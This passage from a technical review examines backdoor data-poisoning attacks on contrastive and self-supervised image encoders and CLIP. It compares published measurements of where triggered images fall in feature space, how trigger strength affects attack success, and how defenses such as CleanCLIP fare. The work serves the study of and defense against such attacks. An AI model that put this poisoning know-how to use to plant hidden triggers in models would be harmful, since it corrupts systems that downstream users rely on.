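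A more serious problem is that the derivation doesn't rescale the mixed vectors to length 1, as the SimCLR loss does. The average of two vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they point the same way. If $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ are perpendicular and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mix has length 0.71, and its dot product with an identical copy is only 0.5. The derivation treats this shortfall as poor alignment, which the encoder can correct only by bringing the trigger and the target class together. But the SimCLR loss uses the cosine, which divides by length, so two identical mixes have a cosine of 1 whatever the angle between $f(x)$ and $f(r)$. The two views can therefore match perfectly with no link between trigger and target class, and the bound no longer follows.

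The argument can be partly repaired if the weight of the trigger differs between views. One crop may contain most of the dog and a corner of the patch, and the other the reverse. Two mixes with different weights point in the same direction only if $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ do, so aligning the mixes would link the trigger to the dog. But the encoder can also align the views by ignoring the trigger. That probably explains why the attack almost disappeared when Saha and colleagues allowed the trigger in only one view, since detecting it no longer helped to match the views. On this reading, the trigger must appear in both views often enough for detecting it to help match them, and the differences between views then tie it to the subject.

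Research on competing features gives another reason to doubt a fixed $\alpha$. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added information shared by both views of an image, such as a handwritten digit laid over a photograph. A few bits of easily learned information could suppress or completely prevent the learning of other features. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that an encoder can minimize the contrastive loss and still miss some features, and that the difficulty of telling the training images apart affects which features it misses. Training therefore partly determines a trigger's weight, which could end up near 0 or near 1.

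Other results are more favorable to the model. Chen, Luo and Li trained SimCLR on canvases holding several handwritten digits at once. A linear head could recognize single digits with about 99 percent accuracy whether training used one digit per canvas or eight. So an encoder can keep features of several things in the same picture, which is the part of the mixing model that the attack needs most. It seems best to treat the derivation as a sketch of how a link could form, and to base the case for that link on measurements.

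### The same attack with and without labels

Li and colleagues made those measurements in 2023 by running supervised and contrastive attacks side by side. They used CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-100, with ResNet-18 as the network and SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo as the contrastive methods. They poisoned 1 percent of the training images. In the main comparison these all came from the target class and carried the same kind of whole-image pattern under both kinds of training, so no label was false. This makes the comparison fairer than one based on BadNets, where removing the labels also removes the attacker's main tool. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

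| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7 | 98.3 | 61.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 98.4 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 48.1 |

Removing the labels helped the attacker in two of the three CIFAR-10 runs and hurt on ImageNet-100, but it never stopped the attack.

To locate the triggered images, they used the entanglement ratio, the share of a clean target-class image's nearest neighbors that carry the trigger. They averaged it over 1,000 such images, with a pool of 800 poisoned images and 800 from each class, and calculated the same share for every class.

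In contrastive encoders, the ratio was much higher for the poisoned group than for any non-target class, whereas in supervised networks it was no higher. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the poisoned group's ratio was about 31 percent, roughly the same as for clean images of the target class. Chance would give about 1 percent, since there were 101 groups in the pool.

This figure doesn't show that the trigger pulls images of other classes toward the target class, because the poisoned images all show the target class and could score about as high even if the trigger had no effect on the encoder. It does show that contrastive training, unlike supervised training, leaves these images with their own class. CIFAR-100 is also an extreme case. One percent of its training set is 500 images, which is every training image of the target class, so the encoder was never trained on that class without the trigger.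 CIFAR-100 also has only 600 images per class, so some of the 800 in the sample must have been repeats or augmented copies.

An earlier version of the measure, in the CTRL paper, avoids the problem. It takes 1,000 triggered test images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes and counts how many of each image's 100 nearest clean neighbors belong to the target class. An encoder that ignored the trigger would score about 10 percent. At the right trigger strength, the score reached 100 percent, so even a triggered truck or frog had only target-class images as its nearest clean neighbors. This is the strongest evidence that the trigger itself changes where an image lies. A t-SNE plot in the same paper also shows triggered test images mixed in with the target class after SimCLR training, though whether they form a dense group of their own within it is a separate question.

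Other measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns the trigger and the subject together. In contrastive training, the loss on poisoned images fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean ones, whereas in supervised training it fell much faster. The researchers also cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and fitted a new head each time. From the earliest cut to the full encoder, clean accuracy rose from 64.5 to 83.1 percent and the attack success rate from 15.2 to 86.4 percent. The attack therefore became effective as the encoder got better at recognizing the subject, whereas a trigger detected as a simple texture might be expected to work well from the early layers. Three other network designs showed similar entanglement.

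The supervised networks still trained for only 20 epochs and the contrastive encoders for 500, to reach similar clean accuracy. Longer supervised training might have changed how far apart the triggered and target-class images were in feature space.

### Making the trigger stronger

If a contrastive backdoor depends on the subject of the poisoned images, a trigger strong enough to obscure the subject should destroy the backdoor. A stronger trigger should only help a supervised backdoor, because the label alone ties the trigger to the target class. Li and colleagues tested this by increasing the trigger's strength from zero until it dominated the image.

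The attack success rate rose to about 100 percent in the supervised networks and stayed there, but in the contrastive encoders it rose to 100 percent and then dropped sharply. Information about the subject declined gradually over the same range, and the attack worked best while some of that information remained. The entanglement ratio rose and fell much as the success rate did.

They explain that the attack needs the poisoned images to be connected both to one another and to clean images of the target class. A faint trigger fails because the encoder places each image by its subject, so the trigger hardly connects the poisoned images to one another. An overwhelming trigger connects them strongly to one another but leaves too little of the target class in them to connect them to clean images of that class.

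Enlarging a patch trigger had the same effect. For SimCLR, the attack success rate rose from 9.8 percent with a single pixel to 57 percent with a small patch, then fell to zero once the patch covered a substantial part of the image. BYOL and MoCo peaked at about 65 percent with a somewhat larger patch, then fell to nearly zero. With supervised training, the attack success rate again rose and stayed high.

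The single-pixel result suggests that the count includes test images of the target class, since a model that ignores the trigger would then score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10. If so, the fall to zero means that even real target-class images were classified as another class once they had the patch. The encoder still responded to the trigger, but it apparently placed all triggered images in a region that the head assigned to another class.

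The CTRL paper found the same rise and fall. It also found that, as the trigger grew stronger, the entanglement ratio began to fall before the attack success rate did. The paper's explanation is that the head divides feature space into large regions, so triggered images can drift some way from the target class before they cross into another region. A high success rate alone is therefore not proof of entanglement, even for a contrastive encoder.

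### How strong the link is in practice

Later researchers agree that the link can form but find it weaker than the early figures suggest. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated both attacks with encoders that reached about 90 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With SimCLR, CTRL succeeded 32 percent of the time and the patch 21 percent. They also tracked the similarity between the average triggered image and the average target-class image during training, and neither attack ever brought the two very close.

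Their explanation is that the derivation covers only half of the loss. Multiplying the NT-Xent loss by its constant $\tau$ splits it into two parts:

$$\tau\,\ell_{i,j} = -\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j) + \tau \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right).$$

The cross term comes from the first part. The second part works against it, because it also pushes apart different images with the same trigger. In the mixing model, the shared trigger component adds about $\alpha^2$ to the similarity between two different dog images with the trigger, and the encoder can reduce this by giving the trigger less weight. This pressure is probably modest at low poisoning rates, because a batch of 512 contains only about five poisoned images when 1 percent of the images are poisoned.

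Part of the gap between the two sets of results also comes from the choice of augmentations, because blurring removes some triggers. Longer training does not seem to be the cause, since in the CTRL paper the attack's success rate with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 75 percent when training went from 600 to 1,000 epochs.

Sun and colleagues then trained a network to generate a different trigger for each image, chosen to stay close to the target class throughout simulated contrastive training. This raised the attack success rate to 91 percent for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and to between 96 and 99.8 percent on ImageNet-100. In their plots, the triggered images overlap with the target class. But Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, found that these triggers contain strong features of the target class, and that 80 to 90 percent of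 triggered images went to that class even when the encoder had trained on clean data. After they corrected for this, the success rate fell to 9 to 18 percent on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 47 percent on ImageNet-100. Much of the attack's success therefore requires no learned link between trigger and class, because the triggers make images look like the target class to any encoder.

In the same paper, Chen, Gui and colleagues directly tested whether labels make an encoder more or less vulnerable. They trained with and without labels on images altered as in Saha and colleagues' attack, with a patch on target-class images only. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 24.8 percent of the time with labels and between 34 and 70 percent without them. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 80.9 percent with labels and 40 to 69 percent without. The ImageNet-100 result makes sense if a supervised network can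 fit a correctly labeled image from its subject and has little need for the patch, as Turner and colleagues found for their simplest clean-label attack. A contrastive encoder can use any detail that helps it match two views, including the patch.

They also offer a reason why the simpler attacks often fail. Take $u$ as the direction of the target class and split the features $v$ of a triggered image into a part along $u$, of length $a$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The similarity to the target class is

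$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

A patch that the encoder associates with the target class increases $a$, but a triggered panda image still has its panda features, which make up most of $v_\perp$. If $a$ is 1 and $v_\perp$ has length 2, the similarity is only 0.45. An attack that also taught the encoder to ignore the original subject when the trigger was present had success rates between 65 and 97 percent on ImageNet-100. This supports the general account because it shows that the attack improves when triggered images move closer to the target class and away from their own.

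### How semantic grouping carries the trigger

The trigger's link to the target class depends on the same grouping by subject that Huang and colleagues observed. The poisoned images show the target class, so the encoder places them with other images of that class. Because the poisoned images share the trigger, the encoder learns to represent it as another feature of that region of the space. A truck image with the trigger added at test time then has features typical of both trucks and the target class, and it moves toward the target class if the target-class features are strong enough.

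A trigger can be close to every poisoned image only if those images are also close to one another. If a trigger vector has a similarity of at least $c$ to each of several hundred images, the average similarity among those images must be about $c^2$ or more. For a trigger with a similarity of 0.7 to every poisoned image, that average is at least about 0.5. An encoder can therefore link a single trigger to the whole target class if it groups images well by subject, but not if it scatters that class at random.

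BadNets images stay with their true classes for the same reason. Their trigger appears about equally often on every class, so grouping images by subject doesn't tie the trigger to any particular class. Saha and colleagues got a similar result when they put the trigger on random images.

The label-consistent attack is harder to reconcile with this account. Its trigger appears only on target-class images, yet it mostly failed against Huang and colleagues' frozen SimCLR encoder, probably because cropping often removes a small patch. In the CTRL paper, a patch in a fixed corner of target-class images did no better than chance, while the same kind of patch at random positions succeeded 33 percent of the time. The label-consistent attack also obscures the image's subject, which weakens the features that would connect the trigger to the target class in a contrastive encoder.

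## The case that placement depends on the attack

Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree about where self-supervised training puts triggered images, but they also used different attacks. Sabolić and colleagues ran seven attacks, all designed for labeled data, and looked at the poisoned images in SimCLR feature space. Some attacks hardly moved an image, while others pushed it away from the clean data altogether. On this view, where self-supervised training puts triggered images depends on the attack.

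### Disruptive and non-disruptive poisoning

Sabolić and colleagues call poisoning non-disruptive when the poisoned images still resemble their source class more than the target class, as when a truck with a trigger still lies among the trucks in feature space. They call it disruptive when the poisoned images are less similar to every clean image than clean images of different classes are to one another. The truck would then lie farther from every clean image, including other trucks, than a clean truck normally lies from a clean cat.

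Sabolić and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of UMAP plots of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. In these plots, BadNets images stay with their source classes, while label-consistent images lie apart from the clean data. According to the researchers, Blended and WaNet behave like BadNets.

They also measured distances in the original feature space, though only for BadNets on CIFAR-10. They measured how far adding the trigger moved each image's features and compared this with the distances between images of the same class and of different classes. The shift was very small by comparison. They present the distances in a histogram without summary figures, so the result supports the plot but doesn't give the size of the shift.

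Another measurement covers disruptive attacks. For each class $k$, they fitted a probability density $p_k$ to the features of all images labeled $k$. For an image with features $z$ and label $y$, they then computed the highest density that any other class assigns to it:

$$v_y(z) = \max_{k \neq y}\, p_k(z).$$

A BadNets truck labeled "airplane" should score high because it fits the truck class well. A disruptively poisoned image should score near zero. In both the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 and BadNets on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the images labeled with the target class split into two groups on this score, with the poisoned ones near zero. Clean classes showed no such split.

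The ImageNet-30 result is more conclusive. Its poisoned images mostly show classes other than the target, so a score near zero means that they lie far from their source classes in feature space. A label-consistent image is an airplane, and the score leaves out the airplane class, so a low score shows only that the image is far from the other nine classes. It could still be close to clean airplanes. The claim that label-consistent images are also far from clean airplanes rests mainly on the UMAP plot.

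Two of the seven attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, are designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from the target class in feature space. Sabolić and colleagues report that these images still lie in dense regions of their original classes. But when they used the fitted densities to guess the original class of suspicious images, they were right only 42.1 percent of the time for Adap-Patch and 36.5 percent for Adap-Blend, compared with 92.6 percent for BadNets. They attribute the lower accuracy to the attacks bringing poisoned images closer to the target class.

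The lower poisoning rate may explain part of the gap. These two attacks poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, while BadNets poisoned 10 percent. The method flags 15 percent of the images labeled with the target class, or about 825 images here, so at least 325 of them must be clean airplanes. It never predicts the target class, so it gets all of those airplanes wrong. If the accuracy figure covers all the flagged images, it could not have exceeded about 60 percent.

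### Why similar triggers can have different effects

BadNets falls into both categories. The trigger was a two-by-two square covering 0.4 percent of the image on CIFAR-10, and a more detailed 32-by-32 Apple logo covering 2 percent on ImageNet-30. Images with the larger trigger occupied a region of their own even though SimCLR was trained without the false labels. The finding by Huang and colleagues that BadNets images stay with their source classes may therefore hold only for small or faint triggers. A logo that often survives cropping makes it easy for the encoder to narrow down which views match, and this may be enough to form a trigger cluster without labels.

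*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trigger's appearance isn't the only factor. The paper studies models that learn features by contrastive training and cluster images at the same time, without labels. Adding patches to the images barely reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean images from ten ImageNet classes. It clustered 89.5 percent of images correctly without the patches and 89.0 percent with them.

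Zhou and colleagues then poisoned 10 percent of the training images, giving each class its own patch, and tested the new model on images with a patch that belonged to a different class. Accuracy fell to 73.3 percent on these images but remained 88.4 percent on clean ones. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, accuracy on patched images was 74.5 percent with the clean model and 10.4 percent with the poisoned one. So a trigger that barely moves images in a clean encoder's feature space can move them far once training has tied it to particular classes.

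Patch size also mattered. Accuracy on patched images was 82.9 percent with 40-by-40 patches, 73.3 percent with 50-by-50 and 79.4 percent with 60-by-60, which resembles the rise and fall Li and colleagues found when they enlarged their trigger. These models have an extra loss that rewards consistent clusters, so the effect may be larger than in plain SimCLR. Zhou and colleagues measured cluster assignments, which don't show how far an image moved.

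It seems difficult for attackers to choose the placement in advance. Sabolić and colleagues used an encoder trained on clean data to design a full-size pattern meant to bring images close to the average clean image of the target class. They blended it into 10 percent of the training images at 20 percent strength. In the encoder trained on the poisoned data, these images did not mix with the target class, and the attack was disruptive by the researchers' own test. Their explanation is that a stronger pattern pulls images toward the target class but also makes them more similar to one another.

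Huang and colleagues tried the reverse, allowing the trigger to replace the whole image and choosing it so that triggered images would lie close together and far from every clean class. The attack succeeded 99.7 percent of the time against ordinary training but only 1.0 percent against their full defense. They suspect that a trigger designed for one encoder loses much of its effect when the victim trains another from scratch. They report only success rates for this test, so we don't know whether the images formed a cluster in the new encoder.

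### Conflicting reports on clean-label attacks

Three studies plotted clean-label images from CIFAR-10 after SimCLR training, and their results differ:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sabolić and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made before adding the trigger | Adversarial noise, up to 16 brightness levels | Adversarial noise, up to 16 brightness levels | None |
| Trigger | One 2×2 square | A 3×3 pattern in each corner | Faint frequency pattern over the whole image |
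| SimCLR training | 1,000 epochs, with blur | 100 epochs, without blur | 500 epochs |
| Reported placement | Among clean target-class images | Outside the clean data | Overlapping the target class |

Sabolić and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations, such as adversarial pixel changes that obscure the subject, may move the images away from the clean data in feature space. This fits the contrast with Li and colleagues, who added only the trigger to randomly chosen target-class images. Those images still clearly showed the target class, so grouping by subject would be enough to keep them near the clean images of that class.

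But the noise can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues used it at the same maximum strength and found the triggered images among the clean ones. The difference in triggers is a more likely cause. Four three-by-three patterns cover 36 pixels, nine times as many as a single two-by-two square. They are also harder to crop out. If a random crop keeps a given corner with probability $p$, it keeps at least one of the four corners with a probability of up to $4p$. The trigger helps match two views only if it appears in both, which happens with probability $p^2$ for a square in one corner and up to $16p^2$ for patterns in all four. Learning the four-corner trigger as a feature would therefore have helped the encoder much more.

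Blurring may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues randomly blurred images during SimCLR training, which trains an encoder to ignore fine detail such as adversarial noise. Sabolić and colleagues used SimCLR code that omits this step, so their training did less to make the encoder ignore the noise. They also trained for a tenth as many epochs and used a different target class. Neither group tested the noise and the trigger separately, so their relative importance remains unclear.

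The placement of label-consistent training images also poorly predicts how the backdoor behaves. The poisoned training images carry both noise and trigger, but at test time the attacker normally adds only the trigger. If the noise, rather than the trigger, pushes the training images away from the clean data, a triggered truck at test time would not shift the same way. This could help explain why the attack mostly failed with the frozen encoder of Huang and colleagues.

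Sabolić and colleagues conclude that poisoned images end up far from clean images of the target class whether the attack is disruptive or not. Li and colleagues found overlap, so this conclusion does not hold in general. None of the seven attacks was designed for unlabeled data. Attacks of that kind are meant to place triggered images from other classes among the clean images of the target class, an outcome that neither the disruptive nor the non-disruptive category covers.

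### How a dense group can overlap a class

Li and colleagues also found that triggered images lie much closer together than clean ones, which seems at odds with their finding of overlap. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the average normalized distance between two triggered images was 0.0, compared with at least 0.56 for two clean images of the same class. The 0.0 is presumably the smallest average in the comparison, since the triggered images probably did not have identical features. They were still close enough together for a clustering algorithm to pick out nearly all the poisoned training images.

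A test on a different dataset suggests that triggered images cluster regardless of what they show. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then fitted a classification head to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 53.3 percent on clean images and 18.1 percent on triggered ones. In tests of this kind, the classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class.

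A simplified example shows how such a group can also overlap the target class. Suppose every clean cat lies 7 units from the average cat, each in its own direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so two cats are about $\sqrt{7^2 + 7^2} \approx 10$ units apart. Add several hundred triggered images that lie within 1 unit of one another. If the group's center is $d$ units from the average cat, in a direction along which the cats don't vary, each clean cat is about $\sqrt{7^2 + d^2}$ units from the group.

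| Position of the triggered group | Distance $d$ from the average cat | Distance from a clean cat to the group | Distance between two clean cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the class | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Beside the class | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside the class | 20 | 21 | 10 |

When the group of triggered images is inside the class, every clean cat is closer to the triggered images than to other cats, so a method that counts the neighbors of clean cats, such as the entanglement ratio, would find very strong overlap. When the group is beside the class, a clean cat has about as many triggered images as other cats among its neighbors. When the group is outside, no clean cat has a triggered neighbor. But in all three cases, the nearest neighbors of a triggered image are other triggered images, and the group is far denser than the class.

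Researchers therefore can learn almost nothing from density about where the group is. The result can also depend on whose neighbors they count, because the same group can look mixed in when they count a clean cat's neighbors and isolated when they count a triggered image's. Real classes are less regular than this example, and some cats will be much closer to each other than 10 units. But the example shows that the two findings of Li and colleagues can both hold whether the compact group is inside the target class or right beside it.

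### Reports of triggered images outside the clean data

In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues describe existing attacks on self-supervised encoders as concentrated and out of distribution, meaning that the triggered images lie outside the clean data. Their figures come from BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls the encoder's training. The attacker retrains a clean encoder until triggered images have nearly the same features as a few reference images of the target class.

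The average cosine similarity between two triggered images was 0.99 (an angle of about 8 degrees), compared with 0.27 (about 74 degrees) for clean images. Triggered images cluster this tightly because the attack is designed to pull them all toward the same few points. An attacker who only poisons data can't do this, so the figure doesn't apply to attacks like that of Saha and colleagues.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the triggered images lay outside the clean data by measuring the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of points would have to move to match another. The distance was 0.1073 between triggered and clean images and 0.0075 between two random sets of clean images. But the clean images come from the whole training set, so a sample of clean cats would also be farther from them than a random set is, because it covers only one class. The feature values are more convincing,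 because triggered images had values above 1.0 in a few of the 512 coordinates, while almost all the values for clean images were below 1.0.

These triggered images could lie outside the encoder's training data and still be inside the target class, if that class looks unlike anything in the training data. Tao and colleagues compared them with the images used to train the encoder, but the target class belongs to a later task with its own data. Their diagram of the problem shows the triggered images packed into a small part of the target class.

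Tao and colleagues then designed an attack, DRUPE, that spreads triggered images through the target class and keeps them close to the clean data. It reduced the distance between triggered and clean images about tenfold and the similarity among triggered images about threefold, with a comparable success rate. Triggered images therefore do not have to be tightly clustered or far from clean images for a backdoor to work in a self-supervised encoder, at least when the attacker controls its training.

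Sun and colleagues used a different measure for their finding that neither the randomly placed patch nor CTRL brings triggered images very close to the target class. They added the trigger to training images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared the average feature vector of these images, $c_{\text{trig}}$, with the average $c_k$ of each clean class:

$$S = \frac{\cos(c_{\text{trig}}, c_t)}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k} \cos(c_{\text{trig}}, c_k)},$$

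where $t$ is the target class. A value of 1 means that the triggered images are no closer to the target class than to the average class.

This measure describes the average triggered image. The attacks mostly failed in these runs, so most triggered images from other classes were outside the target class's region. Even if a third of them had moved into that region, the average could have stayed far from it. Li and colleagues did find overlap, but their attack, which used a similar pattern, had nearly always succeeded.

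Li and colleagues' encoder also had lower clean accuracy than Sun and colleagues' encoder (82.1 percent versus 89.8 percent). Sun and colleagues attribute their weaker results with CTRL to their better contrastive training and point out that a victim would prefer the more accurate encoder. The two studies therefore disagree more about how often these attacks succeed than about where a successful attack puts triggered images.

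### Reported placements by attack

| Attack | Effect on the image | Training | Reported placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Tiny square, subject intact | Supervised | Own cluster (Huang and colleagues) |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Tiny square, subject intact | SimCLR | With the source classes (Huang and colleagues; Sabolić and colleagues) |
| BadNets, ImageNet-30 | Larger logo, subject mostly intact | SimCLR | Outside the clean data (Sabolić and colleagues) |
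| Blended and WaNet | Faint overlay or slight warp | SimCLR | With the source classes (Sabolić and colleagues) |
| Overlay designed to approach the target class | Pattern blended in at 20 percent | SimCLR | Outside the clean data (Sabolić and colleagues) |
| Label-consistent, one square | Subject obscured by noise, tiny square | Supervised | Own cluster (Huang and colleagues) |
| Label-consistent, one square | Subject obscured by noise, tiny square | SimCLR | Among clean target-class images (Huang and colleagues) |
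| Label-consistent, four corners | Subject obscured by noise, four small patterns | SimCLR | Outside the clean data (Sabolić and colleagues) |
| Frequency pattern on target-class images | Faint change to the whole image | Supervised | Own cluster (Li and colleagues) |
| Frequency pattern on target-class images | Faint change to the whole image | SimCLR | Dense group overlapping the target class (Li and colleagues); average far from the target class when the attack mostly fails (Sun and colleagues) |
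| Trigger generated for each image | Adds features of the target class | SimCLR | Overlapping the target class (Sun and colleagues) |
| BadEncoder | Small patch | Attacker retrains the encoder | Dense group outside the encoder's clean training data (Tao and colleagues) |
| DRUPE | Small patch | Attacker retrains the encoder | Spread through the target class (Tao and colleagues) |

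## Labels, loss function or augmentation as the cause of the difference

Differences between attacks explain many of the conflicting placements, but not why the same BadNets images clustered when Huang and colleagues trained with labels and stayed with their source classes when they trained without labels. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to supervised training and partly to the strong augmentations in self-supervised training, which they say damage the trigger so that the encoder cannot learn it. Labels and augmentation could therefore both be responsible, and the two training runs also used different loss functions.

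### What changed between the two training runs

| | Supervised run | Self-supervised run |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Labels, some of them false | Two views of the same image |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | NT-Xent |
| Augmentation | Random crop, horizontal flip | Random crop and resize, flip, color distortion, blur |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
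| Poisoned images plotted | All | 30 percent |

The difference in plotting is probably the least important. Huang and colleagues describe running t-SNE on all samples and then choosing which to show. If they did it in that order, showing fewer poisoned images makes them look sparser but doesn't change their positions.

The difference in training length is also smaller than it looks. With 50,000 images, the supervised run made about 78,000 updates to the network's weights and the SimCLR run about 98,000. SimCLR processed far more images because each update used two views of 512 images, for a total of 100 million views compared with 10 million in the supervised run. But Huang and colleagues cut SimCLR to 100 epochs, or 10 million views, for their defense, and the backdoor still mostly failed. Sabolić and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, without blur, and found BadNets images among their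 source classes. So neither long training nor blurring is necessary for BadNets images to end up there.

This leaves the labels, the loss and the other augmentations. Separating them requires training that combines them differently.

### A contrastive loss with false captions

CLIP, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, offers such a combination. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and their captions, with a contrastive loss that pulls each picture toward its own caption and pushes it away from the others in the batch. If $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the feature vectors of picture $j$ and its caption, scaled to length 1, the loss for the picture is

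$$\ell_j = -\log \frac{\exp(I_j^\top T_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(I_j^\top T_k/\tau)}.$$

A matching term compares each caption with all the pictures. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled training images.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to random pictures and replaces their captions with captions about bananas. If one ignores the scaling to length 1, the loss above pushes a picture's features in the direction

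$$-\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial I_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(T_j - \sum_{k} p_k T_k\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $k$. This is the same push that cross-entropy produces, with caption vectors in place of the class weight vectors. The captions of the poisoned pictures all have similar vectors, so every triggered picture moves toward roughly the same point. A false caption therefore acts much like a false label, even though the loss is contrastive.

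In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3 million captioned pictures, 1,500 of which they had poisoned. They took 500 ImageNet test pictures of various classes, added a faint overlay as the trigger, and compared each picture with its triggered copy. In a t-SNE plot, the triggered copies clustered together, away from the originals.

Their distance measure is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two feature vectors, so a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - d/2$:

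| Model | Average distance | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.800 | 37° |
| Trained on poisoned data | 1.62 | 0.190 | 79° |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean pairs with an added self-supervised loss | 0.57 | 0.715 | 44° |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean labeled images | 0.71 | 0.645 | 50° |

The overlay changes a picture's features somewhat even in a clean model. In the poisoned model, the features of a picture and its triggered copy are almost unrelated. The measure is a squared distance, which exaggerates the contrast. The ordinary distance between the two feature vectors only doubles, from 0.63 in the clean model to 1.27 in the poisoned one.

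This is good evidence that a contrastive loss alone does not keep triggered images with their source classes. But it doesn't show whether the cluster is separate from the target class or inside it. The plot has almost no target-class images to compare with, because a random sample of 500 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains on average only 0.5 images from the target class, banana.

The last row of the table uses an ordinary supervised loss. Bansal and colleagues started with the poisoned image encoder, in which a contrastive loss with false captions had produced the cluster, and fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on 50,000 correctly labeled images. The cluster disappeared, and the attack success rate for BadNets fell from 99.94 percent to zero. However, the fine-tuning images carried no triggers, so the result shows that fine-tuning can remove a trigger's effect on the encoder, but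 not where supervised training would put triggered images that had true labels.

### Adding a self-supervised loss

If self-supervised training protected an encoder through its loss, adding that loss to image-text training should weaken the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues added one that matches each picture with an augmented copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, ran a similar comparison. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

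| Study and number of pairs | Attack | Image-text loss only | Self-supervised loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, 3 million | BadNets | 99.94 | 90.72 |
| Bansal and colleagues, 3 million | Blended | 99.45 | 99.16 |
| Bansal and colleagues, 3 million | WaNet | 99.17 | 88.42 |
| Bansal and colleagues, 3 million | Label-consistent | 83.58 | 0.01 |
| Verma and colleagues, 3 million | BadNets | 99.88 | 99.03 |
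| Verma and colleagues, 6 million | BadNets | 99.98 | 99.45 |
| Verma and colleagues, 6 million | Label-consistent | 88.27 | 88.01 |

For the attacks with false captions, the added loss made little difference. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. The added loss stopped this attack in one of the two studies and had no effect in the other. Verma and colleagues used twice as much data, but it isn't obvious why that would matter so much. Until someone repeats the runs, it seems best not to rely on either result.

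The same self-supervised loss can weaken the link between trigger and target class once the false captions are gone, but it mostly fails while they remain in the training data and reinforce that link. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on 100,000 clean pairs. With the image-text loss alone, the BadNets success rate stayed at 99.8 percent. With the self-supervised loss alone, it fell to 0.9 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 19 to 13 percent. With both losses, the success rate was 10.5 percent and clean accuracy was 18 percent.

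Verma and colleagues found that adding a self-supervised loss to the image-text loss can make a backdoor harder to remove. They fine-tuned models on clean pairs until the attack success rate was 5 percent or less. This left clean accuracy at 24 percent for models trained on 6 million pairs with the image-text loss alone, but reduced it from 23.9 to 13.1 percent for models that had also used the self-supervised loss. The batch sizes differed (256 and 128), so the loss may not be the only cause.

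These experiments provide less evidence about augmentation. Bansal and colleagues describe training that uses augmented pictures only in the self-supervised part of the loss and the original pictures in the image-text part. The false captions were therefore always paired with an intact trigger. Augmenting the captioned pictures might have weakened the attack more.

### Sparse neighborhoods and tight clusters

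Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe poisoned images in CLIP as outliers with sparse neighborhoods. These images could still form a trigger cluster, because the paper measures sparsity within random batches. Each batch held 1,024 training images, and the researchers measured each image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the batch, with $k$ set to 16 in their illustration. When 1 in 10,000 training images is poisoned, a poisoned image has about a 90 percent chance of being the only one in its batch. Its neighbors in the batch are then all clean and far away, even if it lies close to other poisoned images in the full dataset.

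Huang, Erfani and colleagues also raised the share of poisoned images in the batch from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, or from 1 image to 128. The distance to the $k$-th neighbor dropped sharply for poisoned images and hardly changed for clean ones. This is expected if the poisoned images lie close together, because once a batch has more than 16 of them, all of a poisoned image's $k$ nearest neighbors can be poisoned too. They describe the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from clean data.

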